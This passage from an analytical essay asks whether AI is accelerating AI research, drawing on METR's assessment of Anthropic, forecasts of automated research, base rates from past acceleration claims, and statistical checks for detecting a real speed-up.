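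Davidson thinks METR's findings at Anthropic count against the most extreme form of this limit, since progress sped up there without faster growth in training compute. But he still finds it plausible that computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new methods also help only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. If companies couldn't keep building bigger models, progress in methods might slow too.

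In practice, computing power also grows: the world's stock of AI chips has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI earns money that pays for more of them. This wider loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but its speed would be limited by how fast factories and power stations can be built.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how much AI would have to help research for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort to produce the next doubling, or raise it by about 15% per point.

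Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from a time when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. If researchers went from no gain to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55, each point would correspond to a gain of less than 3%, and the loop would be five to six times too weak to sustain itself. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) similarly concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

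Both papers appeared in September, before METR's assessment, but the new evidence changes this calculation less than one might expect, because the help from AI and the scores both grew much faster than before. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one, or roughly 30 points. If AI made its researchers ten times as productive over the same period, each point raised their productivity by about 8%. Total effort rose by less, because labour is only one input. An average over a year could hide a recent rise in the gain per point, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that gain to grow as models improve.

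### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working ten times as fast, allowing for the easy ideas already used up. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having ten times the staff.

According to the subtitle of her post, if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A simple model can produce such a date. Suppose that a year's worth of progress at the old pace doubles the pace. Anthropic now makes that much progress in six months, so its pace would double in six months, then again in three months, then in six weeks, and so on, becoming infinite after one year. If each doubling instead takes two years' worth of old progress, that point is two years away. The evidence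 fits either assumption, depending on whether AI's contribution began in autumn 2025 or the following spring.

This calculation assumes that every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. Cotra's own point about easy ideas is a reason to doubt this. Overall progress stays doubled only if methods keep improving at about 2.5 times the old rate, so research effort has to keep *growing* 2.5 times as fast as it used to. It used to grow between 2.4-fold and threefold a year. If hiring and purchases of computing power continue as before, AI has to multiply effort by a further $2.4^{1.5}$ to $3^{1.5}$ each year, or about 3.7 to 5.2 times. Since labour is only half of effort in her model, AI's boost to labour has to grow by the square of that, about 14 to 27 times a year. A tenfold boost in October 2026 would have to become at least a 140-fold boost a year later to hold the pace at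 double.

It is unclear whether the boost is growing that fast. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October, so the reported gain grew at a rate of six or seven times a year, well short of what is needed. However, the two polls asked different questions. If the true gain was closer to 2 in spring and had reached 10 by October, it grew at about 25 times a year, which might be enough. A company can also raise the boost by giving its AI researchers more chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But a share can't grow at that rate for long, and the chips have to come from experiments or training.

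Cotra's extrapolation is therefore possible, but only if the loop becomes much stronger than it has been and METR is right about what caused Anthropic's speed-up. If the speed-up was mostly a late gain from reasoning models, as nostalgebraist argues, there is little to compound. Davidson takes METR's result as moderate evidence for an explosion and writes that "it could still go either way". He adds that automating all AI research would make progress much faster even if the pace then levelled off.

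### What forecasters expect

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked 8 people who knew the field and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events, whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model.

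The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI proved better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs. The experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These medians are only a rough guide, because there were just 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Time is also running out, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027.

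Later forecasts are bolder, but they predict when AI will be able to do the research, not how much faster progress will then be. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, and all of them now expect that in 2027 a company could replace its entire human research staff with AI and be better off. As recently as August, the group's most bullish member had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

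Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from keeping only the model runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is their reading of METR's result. When they also require that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May, the date moves later. Most of the other dates come from extending recent trends at Anthropic, so the methods don't independently confirm one another. METR's assessment influenced the group's forecasts more than any other source. Before it appeared, even their most aggressive forecast had given a 1.7-times speed-up less than a 4% chance. They looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion, so it's hard to know how much to trust the same model's new dates.

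## How often claims of acceleration have been right

Forecasts that AI will replace a company's research staff in 2027 assume that a recent acceleration will continue. Of six older claims of acceleration that can now be checked, four were right that the growth rate had risen, but the rate didn't keep rising for another ten years in any of them.

| Claim | Measure | Did the growth rate rise? | How long did faster growth last? | Did the predicted end state arrive? |
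|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams's law, 1904 | Power from coal | No, it held at about 7% a year | – | No, power is still limited |
| Infinite population, 1960 | World population | Yes, over centuries, to just over 2% a year | Peaked in 1963, still about 2% in 1970 | No |
| Automation memorandum, 1964 | US output per hour | Yes, from 2% to 3.2% a year | 26 years, to 1973 | No |
| *Future Shock*, 1970 | Delay before countries adopt a technology | No, delays shrank at a steady rate | – | No, economic growth slowed |
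| Kurzweil's law, 2001 | Computing power per dollar | Yes, from doubling every three years to every year | About 20 years, to 2005 | Not due until 2045 |
| "New Economy", about 2000 | US output per hour | Yes, from 1.5% to 3% a year | Nine years, to 2004 | No |
| Explosive growth from AI, 2020s | US output per hour | Slightly, with little of the rise due to AI | Too early to say | Not due |
| Faster AI progress since 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, from about 8 to 15 points a year | Over two years so far | None predicted |
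| AI speeding up AI research, 2026 | Anthropic's capabilities index | Yes, about 1.9-fold | One year so far | Not due |

The success rate for the six older claims depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Yes, out of six | Estimate for a new claim |
|---|---|---|
| Had the growth rate risen when people made the claim? | 4 | 63% |
| Did faster growth last ten years in all? | 3 | 50% |
| Did it last another ten years after the claim? | 1 | 25% |
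| Did the rate keep rising for ten years after the claim? | 0 | 13% |

The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the rule puts the chance of another success at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

which assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the outset. It avoids the conclusion that something is impossible because it hasn't happened in six tries.

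Small changes to the criteria would change these counts. The New Economy and the faster growth that followed the automation memorandum both fell one year short of the ten-year mark, so with an eight-year limit the two middle counts would be four and two. *Future Shock* would also move into the "yes" column if we measured the time from discovery to product, which shrank by a rising percentage in Frank Lynn's twenty innovations.

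The third count is so much lower than the second because people have to notice faster growth before they can make claims about it. When the automation memorandum appeared, 17 of the 26 fast years had already passed. For Kurzweil's law the figure was about 16 of 20, and for the New Economy about five of nine.

### Forecasting costs from past trends

Six famous claims are a small sample, but researchers have tested thousands of forecasts for ordinary technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They tested each rule by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data up to a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next.

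The best rule was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Another rule combined the two and fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and his coauthors dropped it from the comparison.

Even the good rules gave much less precise forecasts for years further ahead. A forecast of the cost of solar electricity based on data up to 2009 had an expected error of a factor of 2 in either direction for 2020, and a factor of about 5 for 2030.

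Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, came closer to testing for acceleration. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, their model is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant trend and $n_t$ is that year's luck. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data.

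These forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and over longer periods costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. If progress usually accelerated, costs would have fallen faster than forecast. Forecasts also improved when they used up to 16 years of past changes instead of five. If the trends had kept changing, the older data would have been misleading. Trends sometimes changed, but not often enough to make extrapolation useless.

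They also found that good years tend to follow good years, so a lucky run can look like a trend break. In their model for solar panels, costs fall by about 10% a year. With the settings they used, luck alone would double that rate over a five-year period about one time in eight.

Many of the series in these samples are for chemicals, and the chemical data stop in 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Few series cover more than 40 years, and Farmer and Lafond note that computing did accelerate over longer periods. The two studies also share an author and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

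### Jumps and real breaks

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in progress. It began with about ninety suggestions, many from friends and people on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 of the resulting trends. It measures each jump by how many extra years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. For example, if a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year gained 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

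Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had a jump of at least a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend, such as the one produced by the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts chose trends where it expected jumps, so it treats 32% as a rough upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends it examined, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

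The number of jumps also depends on the trend someone expected beforehand. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps worth at least ten years of expected progress if the expected trend was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic.

Most of these jumps were level shifts. AI Impacts noted much faster progress afterwards in only four trends: book production, superconducting temperatures, and speed records on land and in the air. After the invention of printing, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. Some of the other bursts were short; the speed record for jet aircraft, for example, has stood since 1976.

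DNA sequencing had a clearer break in its cost trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded, and dates the break to January 2008, when those centres switched to a new generation of machines. The rates below are calculated from the full series in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

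| Period | Cost at the start and end | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 22% | 33 months |

The new machines made progress four times as fast, measured by halving time, but only for four years. Progress then became slower than it had been before the break. Someone who extrapolated the fast period from 2011 would have expected a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent by 2022. Someone who had ignored the break and extrapolated the old rate from 2007 would have expected about $14,000, which was 27 times too high. (The institute changed how it calculated the cost in 2008, but the cost of raw sequence data broke away from its trend at the same time.)

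### Forecasters who were too slow

Forecasters who extrapolated too little have sometimes made larger errors than those who claimed acceleration. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2021), Way, Ives and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about four fifths, compared with about a quarter in the average projection.

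These forecasters didn't need to foresee an acceleration. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and continuing that trend would have predicted a fall of about two thirds. Instead, many models assumed a minimum cost for solar power, or a maximum rate at which people could install it. Real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimum.

Projections have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that 85% of recent scenarios still put the cost of solar power in 2040 above the paper's central forecast, but mostly because the scenarios start from outdated costs. Forecasts of solar installations have also been low. BloombergNEF's early-year forecasts have averaged about 10% below the actual amount since 2011, according to the trade publication pv magazine.

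Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

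The four tests measured similar skills, so they count as little more than one observation, and the case for raising every forecast of AI progress is weaker than it looks. The same people were far too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued each trend.

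More recent AI forecasts have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. Forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low again, including Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of time horizons. Automatically raising all AI forecasts would have made them less accurate on benchmarks in 2025 and more accurate on time horizons in 2026.

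### Which past cases resemble AI

The six older claims are the ones people still remember, and people remember extravagant predictions better than modest ones. A modest claim that came true, such as an engineer's remark in 2008 that the cost of sequencing was falling faster, never became famous. Leaving out such claims probably makes the success rate too low. But people have also forgotten many false claims about products that failed, and leaving those out pushes the rate up. The cases also overlap, since two are about US productivity and a third is about the computers that helped raise it.

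The choice of cases is also open to dispute. Someone who expects AI to take over research could argue that the best comparisons are the feedback loops behind population growth, which accelerated for centuries, and chip design, which kept the same pace. One acceleration in two cases suggests a base rate of 50%, but that estimate is based on even less evidence.

Robin Hanson's growth modes suggest a third group, the rare changes that transformed the whole economy. In his model, farming and industry each made growth more than a hundred times as fast, and the faster growth lasted. But this group includes only successes. A base rate would also have to count the inventions that might have transformed the economy and didn't, such as the windmill or the printing press, and there is no agreed list of these.

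Every claim in the table came with a reason why the usual limits would not apply. Von Foerster's was communication, the automation memorandum's was self-regulating machines, and Kurzweil's was computers that help design computers. Having a mechanism for acceleration is therefore not enough to set AI apart. It matters more whether the limits that stopped the earlier accelerations also apply to AI. Falling birth rates wouldn't slow AI progress, but a shortage of chips could. The six claims are therefore a reasonable starting point for judging claims about AI, but they aren't enough on their own.

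### Updating from a base rate

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should move someone from a base rate. It works with odds, so a probability of 12.5% becomes odds of 1 to 7. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

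If the pace of AI progress is going to keep rising for ten years, it is almost certain to have risen already. All six older claims of continued acceleration were false, but the rate had already risen in four of those cases, so the chance of seeing a rise when the claim is false is about two thirds. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, which raises the probability of continued acceleration from 12.5% (odds of 1:7) to about 18% (1.5:7). An acceleration that has already happened is only weak evidence that it will continue.

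The next table repeats the calculation with other starting points and stronger evidence. The lowest starting point comes from assuming that a decade of rising growth is as rare as the largest clear jumps in AI Impacts' trends, which averaged about one per thousand years.

| Starting point | Before the evidence | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest jumps in technology trends | 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
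| Six older claims | 12.5% | 18% | 30% | 59% |
| Two feedback loops | 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Two people can agree about the evidence and still reach estimates of 3% and 75%. Even the middle row is uncertain, because six failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 39%.

METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up justifies a likelihood ratio above 1.5, but not far above it, because nostalgebraist's rival explanation hasn't been ruled out. A ratio of 2 to 3 seems fair. Starting from the record of the six older claims, that gives a probability of 22% to 30%.

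METR based its finding partly on Anthropic's test scores and on reports from Anthropic's staff that they were working faster. Multiplying by another 3 for the scores and another 3 for the reports would therefore be a mistake, because it would mostly increase confidence without new evidence. It would treat the three as independent, which would give a combined ratio of 27 and raise the probability from 12.5% to 79%.

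## Checks for judging a new claim of acceleration

With a base rate of about one in eight, judging a new claim depends mostly on evidence specific to that claim. Much of the evidence people offer, such as a steep chart or an impressive new model, would look the same if the acceleration were temporary or imaginary. The checks in this table come from earlier cases in which a similar check distinguished lasting acceleration from temporary or imaginary acceleration, or could have. The waiting times are rough estimates.

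| Check | What counts as a pass | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed unit | Someone chose the measure and the threshold before the data came in | No wait |
| Unseen data | A new slope predicts later results better than a steady line or a one-time jump | About a year for a doubled pace, two or more for smaller changes |
| Inputs | Output grows at a rising rate while spending, staff and computing power don't | Up to a year, if companies publish the figures |
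| Untrained measures | Tests that developers haven't trained for speed up too | A few months |
| Downstream results | People get more finished work or better products, at a rising rate | One year to more than a decade |
| Timing | Each company speeds up after it adopts the supposed cause | One to two years |
| Duration | The faster pace outlasts every one-off cause that could explain it | Two years or more for AI, ten for an economy |
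| Closed loop | Everything the process needs grows along with its output | No wait, but the answer can change |

### Units and unseen data

Henry Adams chose his law of squares because it was convenient, and a fixed unit prevents that kind of choice. Anthropic did better by writing a twofold threshold into its policy before reaching it. But METR's estimate of the company's pace still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how hard the tasks are assumed to be.

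The choice of unit can determine whether AI progress appears to have accelerated, and OpenAI's pretraining loss is a recent example. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and another index, MCI, show no such break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), so people could argue for or against a dramatic acceleration by choosing which measure to cite.

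Techkoll describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long output. A new model might predict the next piece of text much better but gain less from reasoning at length, and a benchmark would show only the net effect. Gregory Lewis compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which doesn't change in step with intelligence.

Fixing a unit early doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful. METR's time horizon was a clear measure until models outgrew the tasks.

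A curve should also predict results not used to fit it. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to 15 models failed to predict the results of the next few. Epoch AI found that accelerating trends predicted unseen scores better than a single straight line on three of four measures.

A one-time jump in scores is the easiest alternative explanation for apparent acceleration to overlook. Suppose scores jump by 5 points and then keep rising at the old rate, and eight models come out at even intervals over the following year, starting with the one that made the jump. If an analyst fits a line to those eight scores and forces it to start where the old trend ended, its slope will be 7 points a year too steep. Letting the line start higher removes this error but nearly doubles the uncertainty of its slope.

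### How much eight models can show

Eight models over a year is about as much data as one leading company produces. Suppose their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The dates $t_i$ run from 0 to 1 in steps of a seventh, so the squares of their distances from the midpoint add up to 6/7. The standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{6/7}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points a year}.$$

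A change usually counts as detected if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from the old slope, which here means 6.4 points a year. But a true change of that size would be detected only half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. The next table assumes an old slope of 15 points a year.

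| Data after the break | Standard error of the slope | Change detected four times in five | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models in six months | 8.0 | 23 | 2.5 |
| 8 models in one year | 3.2 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 models in two years | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

A year of data will nearly always reveal a doubling in the pace of progress, but it would reveal a 1.3-fold increase only 28% of the time. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an increase of that size at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up is therefore compatible with a modest one, unless its index is much less noisy than these data.

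These figures are optimistic because they treat the old slope as known exactly. If the old slope also comes from eight models in one year, the smallest reliably detectable change rises from 9 to 13 points a year. Models also share parts of their training. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models in METR's chart are versions of public models with the same dates. If so, they add less information than two separate models would.

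Choosing the break date after seeing the data weakens the result further. With a single date fixed in advance, chance alone produces a "significant" change 5% of the time. Someone who tries ten dates and keeps the best one has ten chances to be lucky. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would succeed by luck

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A common remedy is to require about 3 standard errors instead of 2. With eight models in a year and a known old slope, the detectable change then rises to about 12 points a year. Anthropic's own estimate in April, which depended almost entirely on one model, could not have met such a standard. OpenAI's break in February 2026 deserves the same suspicion, though a sevenfold change is much harder to put down to luck.

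### Inputs, tests and finished work

Faster progress can be credited to better methods only if the growth of inputs hasn't risen to match. The fastest supercomputers, for example, kept up with Kurzweil's schedule for years partly because their buyers spent more and more on them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing budget has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Fourfold growth can fund a lot of progress, but it explains a speedup only if budgets used to grow more slowly, which a three-year average doesn't show.

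Steady total computing power can hide a shift towards reinforcement learning, as may have happened at Anthropic. Companies also rarely reveal how much computing power they use for experiments, and Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic depends on that figure.

Developers had little reason to train for the odd conditions of WeirdML, and scores on it didn't accelerate. OpenAI's pretraining loss shows no break in trend in 2024 either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so this isn't surprising. Both results fit the view that the 2024 acceleration came from a new stage of training aimed at work that a program can check.

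Lewis also warns against treating the ECI and METR's time horizon as independent evidence of the 2024 acceleration. People build benchmarks with current models in mind, so both measures may share a distortion. Pretraining loss can also mislead. If OpenAI trained its later models on a larger share of code, they would predict its codebase better without improving as much at anything else.

Most people care about finished work, which is the last thing to change when AI progress speeds up. Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up eight years later. The length of the tasks AI handles inside companies changes sooner, and Naam found that at OpenAI and Google it was far below what benchmarks implied.

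Revenue also responds sooner. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Its longer-term trend was about tenfold a year.

An industry's revenue growth rate can rise even when no company's does. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd therefore suggested watching what happens once Anthropic earns most of the industry's revenue. If Anthropic then keeps growing close to tenfold a year, total AI revenue will have accelerated. If it slows to OpenAI's rate, much of the earlier rise came from Anthropic taking market share.

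### Causes that fit and speeds that last

The cost of DNA sequencing departed from its old trend in the same months that laboratories switched to new machines, which is strong evidence that the machines caused the change. The 2008 financial crisis fails this timing check as an explanation for the US productivity slowdown, because the slowdown started first. Comparing AI companies that adopt the same tool at different times is also useful, though a new method can take months to reach a finished model.

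Timing is less helpful when several causes arrive together, as they may have at OpenAI in early 2026. The faster fall in loss could be a sign of AI helping with research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of saved-up ideas and more computing power within a few months. As support, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it seems a sensible default until someone rules it out.

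How long a speed-up lasts can help separate these explanations, because a backlog runs out. Sequencing costs fell unusually fast for only four years, while the faster US productivity growth of the 1990s lasted nine. For AI, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* provides a useful test. It observed that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November still amounts to tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by then. Duration is the check least likely to mislead, but a forecaster who waits for it may not recognize an acceleration until most of it is over.

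Forecasters can sometimes spot a missing link in a feedback loop before anything speeds up. Population growth stopped accelerating when more food no longer led to more children, and faster chips never produced more chip engineers. One check is to find the input that grows most slowly. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, identifies a candidate in figures that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If better models come from experiments, most of the extra code isn't yet helping to improve them. But researchers may now be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would miss.

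Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR could search for one.

### Three current claims

| Check | AI test scores have risen faster since 2024 | AI is speeding up AI research | Explosive economic growth is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed unit | Yes, a sudden break survives a change of scale | Partly, the threshold is fixed but the estimate varies widely | Yes, world output growing 30% a year |
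| Unseen data | Yes, on three of four measures | Partly, newer internal models stayed above the old trend | No, growth is near its usual rate |
| Inputs | Unclear, since reinforcement learning grew quickly too | Unclear, since computing power for experiments is secret | No, most of AI's boost comes from spending |
| Untrained measures | No | Unclear, OpenAI's loss sped up but may reflect a backlog | Doesn't apply |
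| Downstream results | Partly, revenue has soared but real tasks lag behind tests | Partly, much more code but few extra experiments | No, the effect on productivity is small |
| Timing | Yes, it fits the arrival of reasoning models | Not yet, Google reports no significant speed-up | No, productivity picked up before AI spread |
| Duration | Over two years | One year | Not started |
| Closed loop | Not needed | No, people still set the direction | No, physical work still needs people |

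Several of the passes rely on the same indexes, so adding them up would be a mistake. The claim about test scores is very likely true for mathematics and programming, but unproven for work that is hard to check. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence that it accounts for most of a doubling is much weaker, and the best of that evidence isn't public.

The results for AI research are mixed, but one new piece of evidence favours acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. If progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, the extra data should have lowered the estimate.

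The claim about explosive growth fails nearly every check that applies to it. This is good evidence that an explosion hasn't begun, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because economic statistics lag.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

If the best ECI scores went back to rising by 8 points a year, the acceleration since 2024 would have been temporary. A fall from 15 points to 8 is slightly too small to detect reliably with one year of data, so it would take two slow years to justify a change of view. If scores also began rising faster on tasks such as choosing a research direction, that would support a broader claim of acceleration. Evaluators would need to start a consistent series of such tests now to have an answer by 2028.

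Anthropic's own index gives a fairly sharp test for acceleration in AI research. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic has mentioned an internal model that scores 186.3, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, and METR's 1.9-fold estimate implies an old pace of about 15. A year from now, the best internal model should score about 215 at the recent pace and about 201 at the old one. A score well above 215 would suggest that the loop is getting stronger, though the index is least reliable at the top of its scale.

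A second break in OpenAI's test scores during 2027 would be better evidence than anything from Anthropic alone, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss should also help. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, returning towards the old rate of 0.022 a year, whereas growing help from AI or ever larger training runs would keep it falling fast. Anthropic released its loss curve on 4 December, and Kaplan wants to work with other companies on shared measures. If both companies tested their models on the same text, outsiders could compare their timing directly.

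Explosive growth would require much larger changes. World output growth can't reach 30% a year without first passing 5% and then 10%, and both would be hard to miss. US productivity growth is noisier. If it typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, a two-year average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Growth would have to average about 3.7% in 2027 and 2028 to stand out clearly from the 1.6% average since 2007. A recovery from a recession could produce that without AI.

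Nordhaus's indicators might respond earlier. Falling chip and electricity prices during a construction boom, or robots that build data centres and power stations with few human workers, would suggest that the economy can expand supply as fast as AI companies need it. If productivity growth returns to 1.6% after companies have put the new data centres to use, an explosion in the following few years would look less likely, though optimists could cite the J-curve as a reason to keep waiting.
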